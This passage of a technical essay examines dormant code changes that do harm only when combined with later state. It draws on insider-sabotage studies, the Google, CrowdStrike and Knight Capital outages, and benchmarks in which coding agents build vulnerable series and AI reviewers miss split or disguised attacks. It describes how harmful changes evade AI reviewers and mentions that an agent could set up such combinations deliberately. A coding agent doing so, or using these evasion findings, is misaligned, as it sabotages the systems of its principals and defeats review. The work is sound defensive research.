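People usually noticed the attacks late. They were alerted by an irregularity in 63% of cases and a system failure in 42%, with some overlap. In 71% of cases, the people who noticed were not security staff, and sometimes they were customers. System logs were useful mainly afterwards, when they helped identify the insider in 70% of cases.

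In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) looked more closely at 30 of the 49 cases. In 87% of them, the insider had taken technical steps before the attack that the organisation failed to detect, such as setting up hidden accounts or not making backups. In 93%, the insider had exploited weak access controls, including ones that let people release code into live systems without anyone checking it.

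Cappelli and colleagues' study of programming attacks has the most relevant findings on code review. Only 15 of the more than 200 cases then in CERT's database involved programming. Six of the 15 insiders used logic bombs by the study's count, although its case summaries seem to describe seven. The researchers concluded that change controls might have caught the changes in all 15 cases before the code did harm. Some of the organisations already had software that logged every change, but either it let people release code without a second person's approval or nobody checked the logs for unauthorised changes.

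Attacks on source code tend to come after a product goes live. In Dark Reading's *Taking Steps To Stop Software Sabotage*, Dawn Cappelli says that whole teams review the code during development, but once it is stable "nobody is really watching". *Insider Threats in the SDLC* (Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, 2006), a presentation on risks at each stage of software development, likewise lists missing code reviews during maintenance as a reason malicious code got in.

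The CERT researchers also recommend that independent testers check changes to critical systems by rerunning existing tests. This would probably have caught some of the attacks, but it would do little against a date trigger if the testers left the system clock on the current date. Lin's scripts could have passed such tests on any day except his birthday.

All these percentages come from an unusual set of cases. Keeney and colleagues found theirs through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations. They warn that organisations under-report insider attacks because the damage is too small to prosecute, the evidence is weak or the organisations fear bad publicity. Moore and colleagues say their findings cannot be generalised with any confidence. CERT's material also includes the cases of Lloyd, Duronio and Lin, without their names, so the studies do not independently confirm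 the evidence from the prosecutions above.

Prosecuted cases probably over-represent bombs that fired or were badly hidden. Siemens treated Tinley's bombs as ordinary faults for about two years, and might have kept doing so if he had been in town that May. If Lin had deleted his code after surviving the layoffs, there might have been no case. The records also leave out bombs that reviewers caught before they went live, because a reviewer who rejects a suspicious change has little reason to call the police. The proportion of logic bombs that fire before anyone finds them could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests.

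### How far the comparison with agents holds

The insiders' changes resemble work that companies now give to coding agents. Most of the insiders had broad access to live systems. Lin edited existing scripts and Makwana hid his code in a routine program, much as an agent edits existing code when it cleans up a service. Agents also do a lot of maintenance, and Cappelli found that fewer people were watching at that stage. A dynamic check depends on what the code does, so it works the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

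Insiders and agents differ in their warning signs, however. Of the insiders Keeney and colleagues studied, 85% had a grievance beforehand, and 80% had behaved in ways that worried somebody. Much of CERT's advice follows from this, including paying attention to employees after a demotion and closing their accounts on the day they leave. Fannie Mae could have prevented Makwana's attack by cutting off his access a few hours earlier. An agent isn't demoted or given notice, so a company can't use those events to decide when to look more carefully. An agent may also finish its session minutes after making a change, so a defender would have to be as careful with every task as with an employee's last day.

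Insiders' triggers also tended to be connected to the insiders themselves. Lin chose his birthday, Lu used his own account, and Lloyd's code ran three weeks after his dismissal. These connections helped explain the sabotage afterwards, and in principle they could help a tester guess which conditions to try. There is no similar reason to expect an agent's trigger to be connected to the agent, so knowing who wrote the code would not help a tester much. The tester would have to choose conditions based on what the code reads and what is likely to change in the system.

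CERT's most encouraging finding was that change controls might have caught all 15 programming attacks, but this applies only partly to agents. Those controls detect unauthorised changes, and when somebody asks an agent to tidy the billing service, the change is authorised and logged as such. A second person's approval could still help, but only if the reviewer reads the code and considers the right conditions. Agents make this harder because they can produce changes faster than people can study them, and most of the agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had no review at all.

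The largest difference is that an agent may add a condition by mistake. The prosecutors had evidence of intent, such as Lu's searches, Duronio's options and the copy of the commands in Lloyd's home. Lloyd's lawyers could still argue that the deletion was an accident, and the expert's answer depended on how specific the commands were. The "return 0" in the billing function is not specific, so investigating the agent's motives might never establish whether it was sabotage. A company can decide whether to accept the change without knowing this, because a test without the settings file would show the invoices disappearing in either case.

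## Changes that do harm only in combination with later state

Some dormant changes contain no code that is harmful by itself. They do harm only after somebody adds a setting, a record or another piece of code that would be harmless without them. By contrast, the code Davis Lu added already included the kill switch that locked everybody out when his employer disabled his account, so anyone who read all of his code could have found it.

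### What counts as combination harm

Let S be a system, c a change to it, and t a later state, meaning data, settings, accounts or other code that appear or alter after the change. Combination harm requires the following pattern:

```
S            works, no harm
S + c        works, no harm     # the change, under the state at the time
S + t        works, no harm     # the later state, without the change
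S + c + t    harm
```

In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) apply much the same test to series of pull requests. The software must stay safe and pass its tests until the last harmful part is added. They then remove each part on its own, and the harm must disappear every time. The software must also still work without the removed part, since a program that no longer runs would count as safe even if the harm did not depend on that part.

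Lu's kill switch fits this pattern too, with the disabled account as t, so the definition must also require that neither c nor t carries a payload of its own. A typical logic bomb does carry one, such as Lu's lockout or the server-wiping commands in Lin's scripts. In combination harm, the damage comes either from a legitimate function the system already performs or from a failure that occurs when c and t combine.

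The billing change that returns 0 when the settings file is missing meets all these conditions. It deletes nothing while the file exists, the deletion loop was already there, and the company could have safely removed the file under the old function. The version that checks for 2027 does not meet the definition, because that year will arrive without anyone changing anything. An agent could also set up a harmful combination on purpose.

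A reviewer who inspects only the change, or only the later state, cannot find the harm, because it arises only when the two combine. The reviewer may still find a weakness, such as code that doesn't handle a missing value. But large programs have many weaknesses that never cause harm, and which ones will can depend on a state that doesn't exist yet.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

A program called Service Control checks each request from a customer's software against the customer's policies and quotas (limits on use) before Google Cloud carries it out. Each region runs its own copy with its own database. The details of the outage come from *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page where Ventrata, a Google customer, reprinted the official incident report.

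On 29 May 2025, Google added extra quota checks to Service Control. Engineers released the code region by region so that a fault would show up in one place first. Nothing went wrong during the rollout because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change in that time.

Two weeks later, on 12 June, a policy update arrived with some fields unintentionally blank. The databases copied it around the world within seconds. When Service Control read the blank fields, the new code tried to use a value that wasn't there. It had no error handling for this, so in every region at once, Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

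Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had applied the new code's emergency off switch everywhere within 40 minutes. One large American region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many restarting programs overloaded the database. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates, puts the main outage at three hours and lists dozens of affected products, including Gmail and Google Drive. The outage also disrupted companies that build on Google's services, including the code-hosting company GitLab, whose *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption.

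According to Google, a feature flag, which lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time, would have caught the fault in its test environment. The flag would have done so only if a policy with blank fields had also reached the test environment while the flag was still off elsewhere. If engineers had finished turning the feature on before 12 June, the update would have caused the same crash. Google also promised to roll out data gradually, as it already did with code, which addresses the problem more directly.

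### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new versions of the program and, more often, by sending out files of detection rules. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these rules are configuration data, not code.

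In February 2024 a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 fields for a rule to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This mismatch did no damage for five months because every rule of the new type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

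On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported activity of the relevant kind, the sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list in memory and crashed the computer. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update had crippled millions of Windows devices. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

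CrowdStrike tested the new rule type with 12 automated test cases and a stress test, then released several rules to customers without trouble. But the test cases and the early rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field. The program that validates new rules checked the ones sent on 19 July, but it relied on the definition, under which the sensor would supply 21 values. Microsoft's certification tests used the rule files that existed when each sensor version was certified, so they could not cover a rule written months later.

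The company has since added tests that put a specific requirement in every field, and it now releases rules in stages. It also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. This last fix is probably the most valuable because it prevents the crash no matter which rule arrives.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated an accident at the firm, and the account in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) starts in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg was part of the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

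When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would not have stopped once an order was filled, but nothing used it any more, so the change had no effect.

In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated that function. From 27 July technicians installed the code on a few servers at a time. They missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked their work.

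On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

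This accident required more conditions than the other two: the moved counter, the reused flag, the missed server and the flagged orders. It happened seven years after the counter moved and five days after the installation began. No flagged orders seem to have arrived before the scheme opened, and if so, installing the code in stages could not have revealed the problem. The SEC points out that a retest in 2005 could have found the broken counter, and that a simple double-check in 2012 could have found the missed server.

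One of Knight's attempted repairs made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, a normal response when trouble follows a release. The new code had kept the flag from activating Power Peg, the old code still on those servers, so incoming orders with the flag now activated it there too. At Google, by contrast, switching off the new code had worked because that code was one of the parts that caused the crash.

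From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on the warning.

### Why the rollouts missed them

A staged rollout limits the damage from a change that fails under conditions present during the rollout. Google and Knight both staged the rollout of their code. The data that made Google's code fail and the orders that made Knight's fail arrived only after the code was in place, so the rollouts could show only that the code worked without them.

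Google and CrowdStrike also sent out the later data updates much faster than they would have sent out code. This is understandable, since quota policies and detection rules have to change often and most of these updates are harmless. But a data update can make an old line of code run for the first time since the program's release, and the people who write the update may never have seen that line.

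Summaries written after each task would have left out the same information. An accurate summary on 29 May could have read "Added extra quota checks and released them in all regions," and one on 12 June could have read "Updated quota policies." Someone who read both would still not have known that the checks would crash on a blank field.

Harm of this kind can also involve equipment. In October 2026 a cable fault cut one of two power lines to a Google data centre in Britain. According to Google Cloud's incident report, the backup generators did not start because their controller still detected voltage on the other line. Staff had disconnected that line from the centre for repairs, but it was live outside the building, and the controller did not check the position of the breaker. The batteries ran out, and customers had disrupted service for just over six hours. The faulty logic mattered only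 because one line failed while the other was disconnected.

### Whether coding agents build harmful combinations

People wrote the code in the software accidents above, but Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *MOSAIC-Bench*, tested whether coding agents would build a harmful combination out of ordinary-looking work. They wrote 199 series of three tickets (short requests for a feature or a repair) for ten web applications. Each ticket looked routine, but the three together left a security hole. For every series, an automated attack had to fail on a reference version of the software after one ticket and after two, and succeed after all three. This test is slightly weaker than Wang and colleagues' because it doesn't show that each ticket was necessary.

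Nine agents worked through the tickets, starting a new session for each one, as they often would in a company. The finished software was open to attack in between 53.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 85.9% (GPT 5.3) of the series. The agents refused only twice in all the runs. When Steinberg and Gal put a whole series into a single request, the four agents they tested this way produced vulnerable software in 0% to 20.4% of cases, because they mostly refused or wrote a safer version. The wording may explain part of this difference. Steinberg and Gal describe the single requests as ordinary tickets, but in some of the refusals they quote, the agents object that the request openly asks for a vulnerability.

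Agents may miss the combination because they have no memory of the earlier tickets, so Steinberg and Gal repeated the test in one continuous session. They conclude that memory closed about half of the gap between the separate tickets and the single request, but the effect seems smaller in their figures for individual agents. GPT 5.3's rate fell by 22.6 percentage points, about a third of its gap, and GPT 5.4's fell by only 2.

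The agents in this experiment intended no harm. The attacker was the imagined author of the tickets, and an agent could have written an accurate and honest summary of each one. Well-meaning colleagues could presumably write a harmful series by accident, though the experiment can't show how often that happens. Steinberg and Gal kept only about half of some 400 candidate series, choosing those that worked reliably and looked innocent.

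AI reviewers also received the combined diff from all three tickets. This was fairly favorable to the reviewers, because in practice they may see three separate diffs on different days. Ten reviewers approved about 25% of the vulnerable diffs on average, or 16% when they could read the whole codebase.

The reviewers' instructions made a larger difference. Steinberg and Gal told four of these ten, and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B, to think like a security tester trying to break in. The five then approved between 3.0% and 17.6% of the vulnerable diffs. Gemma-4-E4B went from approving about 60% to 11.6%, and it raised false alarms on 4.6% of 608 real pull requests. This improvement takes only a change of instructions, but it may not last. The series had been selected partly for getting past reviewers with neutral instructions, and nobody tried to design new ones against the stricter reviewers.

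Semgrep, a static checker that searches code for known error patterns, flagged 43.7% of the finished changes. It did much better on classic flaws, such as passing a user's text directly to a database, than on flaws in the application's logic. Pattern matching seems a poor way to find changes that do harm only in combination, since each part may be normal code.

### Whether AI reviewers find them

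Wang and colleagues studied reviewers more closely. They built 208 attacks on ten software projects, each with two to eight parts, and checked every attack with the removal test described above. They then had six combinations of review tool and model examine the attacks in several arrangements.

Splitting an attack over several pull requests, rather than putting it all in one, left detection unchanged or raised it by up to 5 percentage points, perhaps because the reviewer had several chances to notice something. Detection fell by 5 to 13 points when 16 genuine, unrelated pull requests came between the harmful ones. It fell by 10 to 18 points when each harmful part shared a pull request with genuine changes and a description that plausibly covered both.

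Detection fell most when the reviewer saw the whole series at once. With 24 harmless pull requests in the series, three tools running the same model found 50% to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed each pull request separately, but only 16% to 22% when they reviewed the whole series together. Hiding the project's history lowered detection by only 4 to 11 percentage points. This suggests reviewing one change at a time while letting the reviewer look up earlier ones.

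In one case, the reviewer described both harmful changes correctly but treated them as deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience, and reported no problem. To identify the attack, it needed to work out what the two changes would do together. Each case was run only once, and another AI model judged whether the review had identified the attack, so small differences in the results may not mean much.

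The most recent test, *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, October 2026), used newer models. Six AI attackers planted defects in 14 widely used open-source libraries, and three AI reviewers then had to find and repair them. The reviewers' instructions specifically included defects that arise only when changes combine. A separate program reran the attack on the repaired code, and a defect counted as missed if the attack still worked, whatever the reviewer had written in its report.

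All the defects were memory-safety errors in C and C++ code, such as reading past the end of a list, the kind of error that crashed CrowdStrike's sensor. Every attack worked on the day of the review if given the right input, so a reviewer never had to consider another date or a later setting.

Overall, the reviewers caught 85% to 91% of the 1,088 defects. The share each reviewer missed, shown in the table, depended heavily on where the defect was.

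| Where the defect was | Defects | Claude Sonnet 5 missed | Claude Opus 4.8 missed | GPT-6-Sol missed | Number missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assigned task | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0 |
| One task, where the attacker also had the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| A history of 50 to 199 real changes, with the defect nearly always split over two or more of them | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |

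The rows involve different tasks, so some of the increase may reflect harder code. To check this, Yang, Lee and colleagues had Sonnet 5 review 143 of the spread-out defects twice. It caught 80% when it saw the full history and 90% when it saw only the altered changes and those that depended on them. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that unrelated work distracts reviewers. But defenders can't reproduce the shorter view exactly, because they don't know in advance which changes an attacker has altered. Yang, Lee and colleagues also didn't check that every part of a spread-out defect was necessary, so some may not meet the strict definition of combination harm.

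When the Claude models missed a defect, they usually approved the code, whereas in 79% of GPT-6-Sol's misses it rejected the code but repaired the wrong place. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the reviewer has found the defect, and somebody still has to test the repair. Monperrus's suggestion to use models from different companies looks promising, because GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the defects that Sonnet 5 missed. However, the study didn't measure how often a second reviewer would reject harmless changes.

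Some misses occurred because the reviewer never looked at any of the planted lines. In the long histories, this was true of 38% of Sonnet 5's misses and 36% of GPT-6-Sol's. In every successful review whose log the researchers could read, the reviewer had looked at one or more of these lines. A review tool could track which changed lines the reviewer has opened and direct the reviewer to the rest.

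Running the code also helped, and reviewers were more likely to catch the change when they wrote their own test input. Sonnet 5 wrote none in 60% of its misses, compared with 27% of its catches. The figures were 52% and 15% for GPT-6-Sol, and 74% and 65% for Opus 4.8. These are only associations, since a reviewer that already suspects a piece of code is more likely to write a test for it.

Passing the projects' own test suites was weak evidence that the code was safe. All three reviewers ran the suites more often in reviews where they missed the defect than in reviews where they caught it, and the tests passed in most of those misses. In one review, Sonnet 5 ran 22 tests and about 800,000 automatically generated inputs without a failure, then approved code that contained the defect.

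## What it takes to show that a change is only a refactoring

However many inputs Sonnet 5 tried in that review, they were a sample, and calling a change a refactoring is a claim about every case. Write old(x, s) for everything the old code does when it receives input x while the system is in state s, and new(x, s) for what the new code does. The claim is then:

```
for every input x and every reachable state s:
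    old(x, s) and new(x, s) have the same effects
```

A function's effects include the value it returns, the errors it raises, the files and records it changes, and the messages it sends. The state includes the date, the disk, settings and user accounts. A state is reachable if the system could ever get into it.

*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. It counts the values a function gets from outside as part of its input when both versions request them. A clock or a settings file can be treated the same way. A checker then has to consider every value they could have, including next year's date and a missing file.

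One mismatch between the old and new behavior refutes the claim that a change is only a refactoring. The missing-file version of the billing change has a mismatch whenever the file is absent, and the 2027 version has one on any date from 1 January 2027. A passing test confirms that the behavior matches for only one combination of input and state. A function that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so testing every combination is feasible only in very small cases.

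The strict claim is too strong for the billing task, though, because even a careful version of the change would fail the definition. The point of moving the limit was to let staff change it, so if somebody sets it to 3,650 days, the new code should behave differently from the old.

Charalambous and colleagues describe weaker definitions for cases like this. Full equivalence requires the same results everywhere, old bugs included. Partial equivalence ignores inputs on which the old version never finishes. Conditional equivalence compares the versions only where the old one had some desired property, which leaves room for a bug fix. For the billing service, the simplest solution is to write down the intended behaviour as a third function and compare the agent's code with that:

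```
function intended_retention_days():
    if settings_file exists:
        return settings_file.invoice_retention_days
    return RETENTION_DAYS          # 2555, as before
```

Neither of the agent's versions matches this function in every state.

### Why no checker can always decide

No program can correctly determine, for every two versions of a program, whether they are equivalent. This follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program M, whether M eventually finishes.

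```
old():   run M
new():   run M, then delete every invoice
```

1. Let M be any program that has no effects outside itself.
2. If M never finishes, neither version gets past it, so the two are equivalent.
3. If M finishes, the new version deletes the invoices and the old one doesn't, so they are not equivalent.
4. A perfect equivalence checker would therefore reveal whether M finishes, which Turing proved impossible in general.

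The same problem arises even if every nightly run has to end. Suppose the new job runs M each night for as many steps as there have been nights since installation, and deletes the invoices only if M finishes within those steps. The new job matches an ordinary job without M on every future night only if M never finishes.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, generalises the result. It states that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, having that behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly tell in every case whether a given program has it. "Behaves like the old billing function" is one such property, so it is undecidable.

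Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, reached similar conclusions by contradiction in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He imagines a perfect virus detector and a program that runs the detector on itself. The program infects others only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so either result is wrong. He applies the same argument to equivalence, using two variants of a program that each run a supposed equivalence checker on the pair. If the checker reports that they are equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, and if it reports that they differ, they behave identically.

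A similar result applies to dormant code. In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur quote an argument by Brumley and colleagues that a tool able to find all trigger-based behaviour would also solve the halting problem. Their survey also includes the objection that Cohen's first argument rules out only detectors that are not viruses themselves. Cohen later gave a more formal proof based on the halting problem.

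These proofs restrict defenders less than they seem to. They assume unlimited time and memory. Selçuk and colleagues note that several of the problems become decidable once either is limited, although the worst cases may still take impractically long. The proofs also rule out only a checker that must always answer yes or no. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, recommends redefining such problems and looking for solutions that work well in practice.

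### Rejecting what nobody can prove

A checker can avoid the contradiction if it can also return "I cannot prove this." That result is of limited use to a virus scanner, which would have to block many harmless programs. It is more useful to a code reviewer, because the old version still works and the reviewer can ask for a simpler change. An agent tidying a billing function has no good reason to write code whose behaviour depends on whether an arbitrary computation finishes.

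It also helps that the two versions are usually almost the same. Researchers call the comparison of closely related versions regression verification. According to *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022), the problem remains undecidable but is probably easier in practice than verifying a program on its own, and it requires no separate specification. One method puts both functions into a single program that gives them the same unknown inputs and asserts that their results match. An ordinary verification tool then tries to prove that the assertion can never fail.

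Charalambous and colleagues built a checker of this kind for C. A language model proposes a contract, a partial description of what the old function guarantees, so that the verifier doesn't have to analyse every function again at each call. The verifier uses the contract only after proving that the old function satisfies it, so a wrong guess cannot produce a false proof. On a public collection of function pairs, the checker gave no false proofs among the pairs it decided. It also found nine pairs that the collection had wrongly labelled as equivalent.

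The checker compares only what a function's callers can observe. In Charalambous and colleagues' example, a fix changes the height of a box, but the calling code reads only the width, so the fix passes. The faulty billing code would not pass for this reason, because the nightly job reads the retention number. The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions finish, so it would not catch a change that made the nightly job hang.

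Agents can now write equivalence proofs as well. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) used Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to speed up functions written in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. The agent had to prove that each rewrite gave the same result as the original on every valid input, and Lean checked the proof. It produced faster rewrites with verified proofs for 156 of 189 functions. Some of these changed far more than a typical agent refactoring does. One replaced an exponentially slow search with a table and ran more than 4,000 times faster.

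The agent also proved 92 rewrites in 17 applications, which other agents had first translated into Lean from languages such as C and Go. These proofs cover only the step from the translated code to the faster code, and the translation itself was checked with tests. Across the 40 programs that Ye and colleagues translated, the translations passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The agent had to choose functions that don't read files or use the network, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do.

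The billing function reads a file, so it would have been excluded. To fix this, Ye and colleagues suggest treating every value that comes from outside the function as an input. The billing function would then have three inputs: whether the settings file exists, the number in it and the current year. This is a small problem for a checker. If it compared the missing-file version with the intended function, it would report a counterexample such as "no file: 2555 expected, 0 returned". For the 2027 version, it might report "file present, year 2027: 2555 expected, 0 returned".

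The agent might reply that the settings file will always exist. Ye and colleagues' method lets the agent state such a condition and prove that the two versions agree whenever it holds. With the condition "the settings file exists", the proof would succeed for the missing-file version, and the reviewer could see what the change depends on. The proof would still fail for the 2027 version. Ye and colleagues also describe a safer design, in which the program runs the new code when the condition holds and the old code otherwise. The billing service would then return the old constant when the file is missing, which repairs the fault.

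A failed proof doesn't show that a change is wrong, since the agent may not have found the proof. A company that rejects every unproved change will therefore reject some good ones. Better tools should make this less common. For example, *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) adds automatic equivalence proofs to a refactoring tool, so developers don't have to annotate their code.

Checks that only resemble a proof deserve less trust. Ye and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for a system that combined a language model's judgement with a bounded checker, which explores a program only up to a fixed depth.

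### What a clean test run is worth

Most teams will still rely mainly on tests. If each test independently has probability p of meeting the trigger condition, the chance that all n tests miss it is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that one test meets the trigger | 212 tests all miss it | 1,000 tests all miss it | 10,000 tests all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 81% | 37% | 0.005% |
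| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |
| 0 (the 2027 trigger, tested in 2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a clean run. If p were 0.3%, 1,000 tests would all miss the trigger only about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 0.3%. For other large numbers of tests, the bound is about 3/n, which gives 1.4% for the 212 billing tests. Even at 0.3%, a nightly job would fail about once a year.

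These bounds assume that the tests resemble real use. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, explain that such a bound applies to a specific operational profile, the mix of demands that the system meets. Realistic tests should include each kind of demand in proportion to how often it occurs. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, also include information about the distribution of inputs in their formulas.

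A thousand tests run on one day cover a thousand inputs but only one date. If they run in 2026, none of them can set off the 2027 trigger, but a year later all of them would. The tests also miss the missing-file trigger, because they all share one settings file that is always there.

Tests are much more likely to reveal a trigger if they vary the condition it depends on. If a tester picks dates at random from the ten years after the task, at least about nine in ten will fall in 2027 or later, so three tests would all miss the trigger at most about once in 1,000 attempts. A trigger like Yung-Hsun Lin's birthday is harder to find by chance. A thousand random dates from the coming year would miss a single day about 6% of the time, but testing every day once would be certain to include it and would take only 365 or 366 runs.

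Random testing has almost no chance of finding a trigger that is one particular 64-bit value. At a billion tries a second, testing all 2^64 possible values would take about 585 years, and finding the right one would take half that on average. However, the code still contains the comparison with that value, so a tool that analyses the code may be able to solve for it instead of guessing.

### Running both versions side by side

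Differential testing reveals more per run than an ordinary test. The tester starts the old and new versions in the same conditions, gives them the same input and compares their effects. Nobody has to work out the correct answer in advance, because the old version supplies it. This makes it easy to add a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used this method on six language models, including GPT-4o. They told the models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and to return the code unchanged if they couldn't alter it safely. They then compared each result with its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. After discarding code that timed out or didn't compile, they had 3,538 refactorings.

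Depending on the model, between 19% (GPT-4o) and 35% of these gave a different output on at least one input. The error rate was roughly 26% both for simplifying the code and for speeding it up, so a request to tidy something isn't necessarily safe. Of the 933 faulty refactorings, 202 (about 22%) passed the existing tests. These models are old, and the rates for current agents on such short programs are probably much lower.

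The same research group released an automated tool, *DIFUZZI* (2026), because setting up this kind of test used to take a lot of manual work. But a fuzzer that varies only a function's arguments would find nothing wrong with the billing function, which takes no arguments. Both versions would match the original on every run until the tester also varied the settings file and the clock.

Newer agents still change what software does in larger jobs. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to move entire software projects to a different language, framework, platform or build system without changing their behavior. The agent actually replaced the old technology in 340 of 520 runs, but only 88 of those 340 passed every fixed test. Each project had more than 6,000 of these tests on average.

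Hong and colleagues then gave each of the 88 to six other coding agents, which had an hour each to find a difference. An agent could reject the replacement only with a test that passed on the original and repeatedly failed on the replacement. At least one agent succeeded in 60 of the 88 cases. Replacing a whole project's technology is far harder than tidying one service, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary refactoring. The approach would suit the billing service, because an agent that reads both versions can notice the branch for a missing file, or the year 2027, and write a test for it. When all six agents find nothing, Hong and colleagues treat this as evidence of equivalence but not proof.

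A language model can also judge a refactoring just by reading it. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) collected 226 faulty refactorings made by the automated tools in popular Java editors. In one, the original code read the first item of an array only if a flag was set. When the editor moved this code into a separate function, it made the program read the item every time. The program then crashed if the array was empty, even with the flag off. This accident resembles a dormant change because the new code works until it is given an empty array.

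GPT-5.4 classified 93.8% of the faults correctly on its first attempt. In 185 of the 226 cases, the program no longer compiled, which any compiler would report. The model caught 38 of the 41 faults that changed behaviour, and Gheyi and colleagues counted a catch only if the model supplied a working test that showed the difference. This is a good result, but the programs averaged only 11 lines. Every refactoring in the set was also faulty, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. The instructions barred tests that rely on the time, the file system or the environment, so GPT-5.4 could not have submitted a test that changed the date or removed the settings file.

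Checks of a program's structure are weaker evidence. *REFINE* (2026) reports that 81.8% to 90.0% of AI refactorings, depending on the model, passed a set of static checks, such as whether function signatures were unchanged, and warns that passing them doesn't prove equivalence. Both billing versions would probably pass such checks, since the function keeps its name and still returns a number.

Running generated tests on every change can work in a large company, but it produces false alarms. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests intended to fail if a new change contains a bug. The researchers filtered the test failures and reported 41 of them to engineers, who confirmed 8 as real bugs, including 4 that would have caused serious failures. That seems a reasonable result for 41 reports, although a less careful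 filter could easily have sent engineers far too many false alarms.

### Comparing differences with the stated purpose

False alarms are common because most code changes are supposed to alter something. Testora, a tool that Pradel (2025) describes in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, tries to separate intended differences from unintended ones. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the pull request and writes up to 40 small tests of the changed code.
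2. Testora runs each test on the old and new versions and keeps the tests whose outputs differ, after repeating them to exclude random variation.
3. The model compares each difference with the pull request's title, description and discussion, and decides whether the developer intended it.

Pradel tried Testora on four widely used Python projects and found 19 bugs that developers had introduced without noticing. One pull request was meant only to add support for more array types, but it made an entropy function return 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same data. Testora also found 11 accidental improvements. One was in a pull request described as a "minor refactor", which was inaccurate because the change had fixed a bug.

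The last step is the least reliable. Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand. Of those that Testora flagged as unintended, 58% really were, and it found 60% of all the unintended ones. Testora used GPT-4o-mini, which was small and cheap even then, so a current model might do better. A check took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model fees, which is cheap enough to run on every pull request.

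Testora would probably never reach the last step for the billing change, because it would run the old and new code in 2026 with the settings file in place, and both would print 2555. If one of its tests removed the file, the old code would still print 2555, but the missing-file version would print 0. The model would then compare this difference with the agent's summary, which describes the current value as unchanged, and would probably flag it. A test with the clock set to 2027 should expose the date-dependent version in the same way.

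However, the result could depend on how the summary is worded. If the agent had described the zero as a routine fallback, the model might have accepted the fault as intended. When an agent writes the pull request, it would be safer to compare differences with the person's original request, which here was only to tidy the service, than with the agent's summary.

Testora also compares only printed output and error messages. If a test ran the nightly job and the job silently deleted every invoice, the two versions could look identical. A tool for checking agents' work would also need to compare the database and files. It should examine changes to settings too. Testora skips pull requests that don't touch the main source code, so it would ignore a later pull request that only removed the old settings file.

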